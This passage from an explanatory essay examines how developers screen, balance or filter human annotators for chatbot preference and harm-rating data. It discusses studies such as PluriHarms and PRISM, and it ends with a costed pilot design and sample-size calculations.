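Correcting labels with a bias term removes an annotator's preference for length without discarding her knowledge, but it needs a good estimate of that preference. If she chose the longer answer in 16 of 20 equally good pairs, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A correction that assumes 80% would leave some of the bias if her true rate is higher, and would favor shorter answers if it is lower. After such a short test, it may be safer to give her only pairs of similar length.

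Exclusion makes most sense for people whose labels contain nothing to recover, such as those who click at random.

### Balancing opposed leanings

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested politically balanced panels in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. They had 1,128 Americans on MTurk rate the accuracy of news articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The lay raters saw only the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The average rating from a small, politically balanced panel correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other.

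This result is encouraging for panels of lay people, although the fact-checkers were an imperfect standard because they didn't always agree among themselves. The match also doesn't show how much balancing the panel contributed, since averaging ratings removes random mistakes too. Raters who preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did those who knew more about politics. Keeping only the raters who agreed with the fact-checkers would therefore have tilted the panel towards the Democratic Party.

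Even when balancing works, it slightly weakens the measured preference for the better answer. Suppose half the annotators favour long answers (g = 1 in the preference formula) and half favour short ones (g = −1), with b = 1 for everyone. When one answer is better by 1 point, the panel chooses it 69% of the time, compared with 73% for annotators who ignore length. A reward model would score the two answers 0.80 apart instead of 1.

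Balancing also requires the developer to find people on both sides, which may be impossible if nearly everyone likes long answers. On questions of fact, the right answer may not lie between the two groups. Five nurses who learned the old dose and five who learned the new one would produce a tie, although only one dose is right.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose the balance of annotators after collecting the labels. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for example one in which half the members are women, and the system fills the seats with suitable annotators and combines their predicted labels. When practitioners designed their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

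This makes the developer's choice visible, and another developer can try a different jury on the same data. But the jurors' verdicts are predictions, which may be poor for people who gave only a few labels. Someone also still has to choose the jurors. Coyne thinks extra weight for a minority group may be appropriate when annotators provide evidence or have authority, but probably not when they extend the designers' own judgement.

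### Excluding people who contradict themselves

A developer can also exclude people for contradicting themselves instead of for disagreeing with others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) did this in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, when they compared two versions of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. One version received each prompt as written, and the other received it with the words shuffled, so "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". Sixty MTurk workers made four comparisons after seeing different numbers of images.

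For each comparison, the workers gave the chance that the first version was better and, separately, the chance that the second was better. The two numbers should have added up to 100%. The researchers dropped anyone whose total exceeded 110% even once, as well as people who weren't native English speakers or who took part more than once. This left 29 of the 60 workers. Both the full group and the remaining 29 preferred the unshuffled version, but the 29 preferred it more strongly.

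This filter doesn't depend on which version a worker prefers, so it shouldn't remove people for holding an unpopular view. It is also quite strict. If careful workers each had a 10% chance of going over the limit on any one comparison, four comparisons would exclude 34% of them. Yet someone who gave 10% both times would pass, because the rule excludes workers only when their totals are too high.

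A stronger effect may not make up for losing workers. With 29 workers instead of 60, the effect has to be about 1.4 times as large, relative to the spread in the answers, for the test to be equally sensitive. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had good reason to welcome a stronger preference because they knew which version ought to win, which a company comparing two new chatbots doesn't know.

The filter may not be necessary for finding out which system is better. The same researchers didn't use it when they tested stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people. They excluded only 10 of 100 workers, for other reasons, and the workers' estimates still matched all five results the researchers expected.

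### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets. In PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In the other, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They chose mostly borderline requests because safety datasets tend to contain too many obvious cases.

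Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Typical (median) annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages look incompatible, but the higher one seems to come from a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent.

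Some of these inconsistencies aren't mistakes. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had practically identical replies. In the other 70, people scored different replies differently, as they should if one was better. The wider pool may have the same problem on a larger scale.

Only 44 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt, reply and model. These pairs are much more convincing evidence of inconsistency, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the 44 pairs don't show how often people rate inconsistently, because the researchers selected them from pairs that were already inconsistent.

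The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the requests in four of those pairs really differed in harm. In one pair, for instance, both requests were about gaining children's trust online, but one concerned children under 12 and the other teenagers. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the observations come from people who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The headline figure counts these observations as inconsistent.

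The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a fairer picture. On those, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Even these figures may be a little high. Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 80 and 65. Many people seem to have thought that the one asking for steps to increase reactivity "ignoring alarms" was worse.

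People contradict themselves fairly often when they rate similar material, though less often than the headline figures suggest. The raters also scored each item on its own, and a person who gives the same reply 60 points one day and 80 the next may still prefer it to a worse reply on both days.

The right response for a developer depends on the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM cases by hand and concluded that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, a person can find a neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers admit that others might classify some cases differently.

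Still, 18 of the 44 cases involved greetings, thanks and other small talk. A developer could eliminate those cases without excluding any annotators by not asking for fine-grained ratings of small talk. For harder cases, a "can't judge" option would let annotators skip questions they have no opinion on.

### What filtering did to the harm labels

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, and divided it by the variance expected if that person's ratings had been grouped at random. A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything in a theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means their ratings varied as much within the theme as they would in a random group.

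They then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. The paper mistakenly describes that gap as the shift caused by filtering.

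Removing inconsistent annotators probably flipped the majority harm label for about 11% of requests, although the paper's best-known figure is 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly sampled five annotators for each request and labeled it harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint of the scale. Compared with sampling from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when they sampled only from the consistent half of annotators, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they sampled only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% looks like the sum of these two percentages.

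Even 11% is probably an overestimate for an ordinary dataset, because nearly two-thirds of the PluriHarms requests came from the middle three of 11 levels of intended harm, where a small shift in the average can change the majority judgment.

None of the changed labels had a trusted answer, so the results show that the consistent half was stricter, but not that it was right. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train reward models on filtered and unfiltered data, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

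The annotators' traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent. The researchers tested race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online toxicity and several psychological measures. None had a statistically significant effect in PluriHarms, and the few significant effects in other versions of the analysis were too small to be useful. A developer therefore can't replace a consistency test with a background questionnaire.

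Clearer instructions for the worst themes might achieve more than removing the worst annotators. In the PluriHarms model, differences between themes accounted for about 51% of the unexplained variation in the ratio, while differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%. Some of the variation between themes must reflect how similar the requests in each theme were, but Chew and colleagues similarly found that error varied more between items than between annotators.

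### Whether strict annotators only look consistent

Under the 15-point rule, an annotator who rates everything between 90 and 100 always counts as perfectly consistent, because their ratings can never differ by 15 points. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had already warned that one annotator may use only the bottom of a scale and another only the top.

Ghafouri and colleagues partly deal with this. As a check, they replaced the 15-point limit with one based on how much each person's scores usually differed between similar items. In a wider pool of PluriHarms pairs, the inconsistency rate fell from 37% to 31%, or to 15% when they doubled the new limit. The ratio used for the harm labels also adjusts for how widely each person's ratings spread. But they don't discuss what happens when ratings reach the end of the scale, and neither adjustment fully solves that problem.

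In a hypothetical example, 11 requests have true severities from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. One theme contains the six most serious requests and another the six mildest, so the middle request is in both. An accurate annotator scores each request at its true severity. A strict annotator adds 40 points but can't go above 100, and a permissive one subtracts 40 but can't go below 0. Each annotator would repeat their own scores exactly if they rated everything again.

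| Ratio (lower looks more consistent) | Serious theme | Mild theme |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate annotator | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Strict annotator | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Permissive annotator | 0.69 | 0.03 |

In the serious theme, the strict annotator looks far more consistent than the permissive one only because five of the six ratings are capped at 100. In the mild theme, the opposite happens. If mostly serious themes outnumbered mostly mild ones, strictness and consistency could be correlated even if no annotator was really unstable. Whether that explains much of the −0.65 correlation depends on how the 150 requests were distributed.

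The ratio also wrongly treats variety as inconsistency. The PluriHarms requests range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful person should give different scores to different requests about self-harm. A better test would show people exactly the same request twice and use only requests they first rated near the middle of the scale.

### Losing minority views

Excluding annotators who often disagree with the others can change whose views the data contain. Suppose 100 parents compare replies, and 25 of them find cheerful openings patronising. Cheerfulness decides the choice in 30 of 100 pairs. On those pairs, the 25 parents choose the cheerful reply 10% of the time, and the other 75 choose it 90% of the time. On the other 70 pairs, every parent chooses the more popular reply 90% of the time.

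The 75 parents then choose the more popular reply in about 90 of the 100 pairs, and the 25 do so in about 66. A rule that requires 80% agreement would remove almost all of the 25. The cheerful reply's share in the affected pairs would rise from 70% to 90%, and a reward model would score it 2.2 points above the other reply instead of 0.85. Agreement among the remaining annotators would also rise, so the data would look more reliable.

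The filter is fine if the company has made cheerful openings part of its house style. But if the company wanted to know what parents like, the filter is a serious error because it excludes a quarter of the parents from the results. As Coyne argues, agreement is the wrong check when annotators represent a population.

When annotators disagree about a fact, the developer should check the evidence first, since the minority may be right, like the three nurses who knew the current dose.

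Dropping the items on which people disagree has a similar effect. Li and colleagues object to treating such disagreement as noise. In their data, people disagreed more about requests with middle-to-high intended harm, where a safety system most needs guidance. They also found that adapting safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of their ratings, which would be impossible if the disagreement were entirely random.

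A repeat test is fairer to annotators with minority preferences than an agreement test. In the example, each of the 100 parents, including the 25 who dislike cheerfulness, would make the same choice twice in about 82% of pairs. People who keep giving the same unpopular answer probably mean it, but they may have misread the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and both can be consistent. A developer could ask a few dissenters to explain their choices before deciding whether to remove them.

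Even a consistency filter can shift the balance of opinion. In PluriHarms, it would have removed mostly permissive people. Because background traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, the remaining group could have looked much the same in age, sex and politics while holding stricter views. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits alone also explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when they allowed the traits to interact. However, most of the variation was between requests, and annotators' traits can't explain those differences.

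Demographic quotas therefore might not restore the views that a filter removed. A more direct check is to compare labels before and after filtering and see which answers lost support.

### A pilot to compare screening rules

A developer can find out whether a screening rule helps by testing it on its own annotators. Some projects have come close. OpenAI hired an unscreened group but never trained a model on its labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues compared different groups of annotators without trusted answers or a reward model. A pilot for the medical chatbot could combine the missing parts:

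1. Survey possible annotators about one kind of exposure, such as previous work comparing chatbot answers, well before advertising the job.
2. Recruit a naive group and an informed group. Test the informed group for bias and competence, but let everyone do the work, including those who fail.
3. Give both groups the same pairs. Some should be gold pairs in which the longer answer is better half the time, and others should be ordinary pairs from the project.
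4. Show each person 15 to 20 pairs a second time, with at least 20 other pairs in between, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.
5. Train one reward model on each group's labels for the ordinary pairs, using the same number of labels.

Letting every applicant work costs more, but the developer can then see what each rule would have excluded and compare the naive group with the informed people who passed the test. It also gives applicants less reason to lie about their experience.

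The gold pairs in the test must be different from those used to measure accuracy afterwards. Suppose every applicant is right 70% of the time and the developer keeps those who get at least 16 out of 20. Those kept will average at least 80% on the test because they were lucky, but 70% on new pairs.

The two groups will probably differ in other ways, such as age or profession. That is acceptable if the developer wants to know which rule produces better labels, since the annotators it hires under that rule will differ in these ways too. To measure the effect of exposure itself, the developer should recruit only people with no prior exposure and expose a randomly chosen half of them, for example by telling them which version the company hopes will win.

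The number of labels depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of independent labels in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these values, distinguishing 75% accuracy from 70% requires about 1,250 labels per group.

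Labels from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better judges than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's results are. A ρ of 0.05 means that people's true accuracies typically vary by about 10 percentage points. If each person gives m labels, the total number of labels has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With 50 labels per person and a ρ of 0.05, that is 3.45 times as many.

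| Labels per person | Labels per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | 181 |
| 50 | 4,300 | 86 |
| 200 | 13,700 | 68 |

Asking each person for more labels soon stops helping. With this correlation, each group needs at least about 62 people, however many labels each person provides. A company with 40 annotators in total couldn't run this comparison reliably. The developer also has to recruit extra people for the informed group, because some will fail the test. If 30% fail, the developer needs to recruit about 123 people to end up with 86.

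The number of different pairs also matters, because if all 86 people judged the same 50 gold pairs, the result might hold only for those 50. It would be better to write 500 pairs and give each person a random 50, so that each pair receives eight or nine labels per group.

At 50 cents a label, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in their cost estimates, 8,600 gold labels would cost $4,300. At $7.50, which Chakrabarty and colleagues paid expert readers for each comparison of writing quality, they would cost $64,500. The repeats and ordinary pairs would cost extra.

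The developer should choose one main measure in advance, most naturally accuracy on the gold pairs. Comparing the groups on four independent measures at the 5% level would give a 19% chance that at least one shows a difference by luck. Repeat consistency and the bias tests can then help explain the main result. For example, if the informed group is more accurate overall but worse whenever the better answer is short, the developer could correct for length instead of excluding people.

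If the pilot finds no difference in accuracy, that estimate will still be uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so the developer could rule out a large advantage for either rule but not a small one.

The reward models need a test set that doesn't favour either group. A model trained on the naive group's labels might correctly predict 72% of that group's held-out labels and 66% of the informed group's, while the model trained on the informed group's labels might show the reverse. Each model would have learned its own group's habits. New gold pairs are a better test of medical accuracy, and labels from a separate sample of parents are a better test of tone.

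This last comparison is also the hardest to get a clear answer from. If the two models were right on 72% and 70% of test pairs, detecting the difference would take about 8,100 pairs per model with separate test sets, though fewer if both models judged the same pairs. Two models trained on the same labels can also differ by chance, so the developer should train several on each group's labels, leaving out different annotators each time, and check whether models from different groups differ more than models from the same group.
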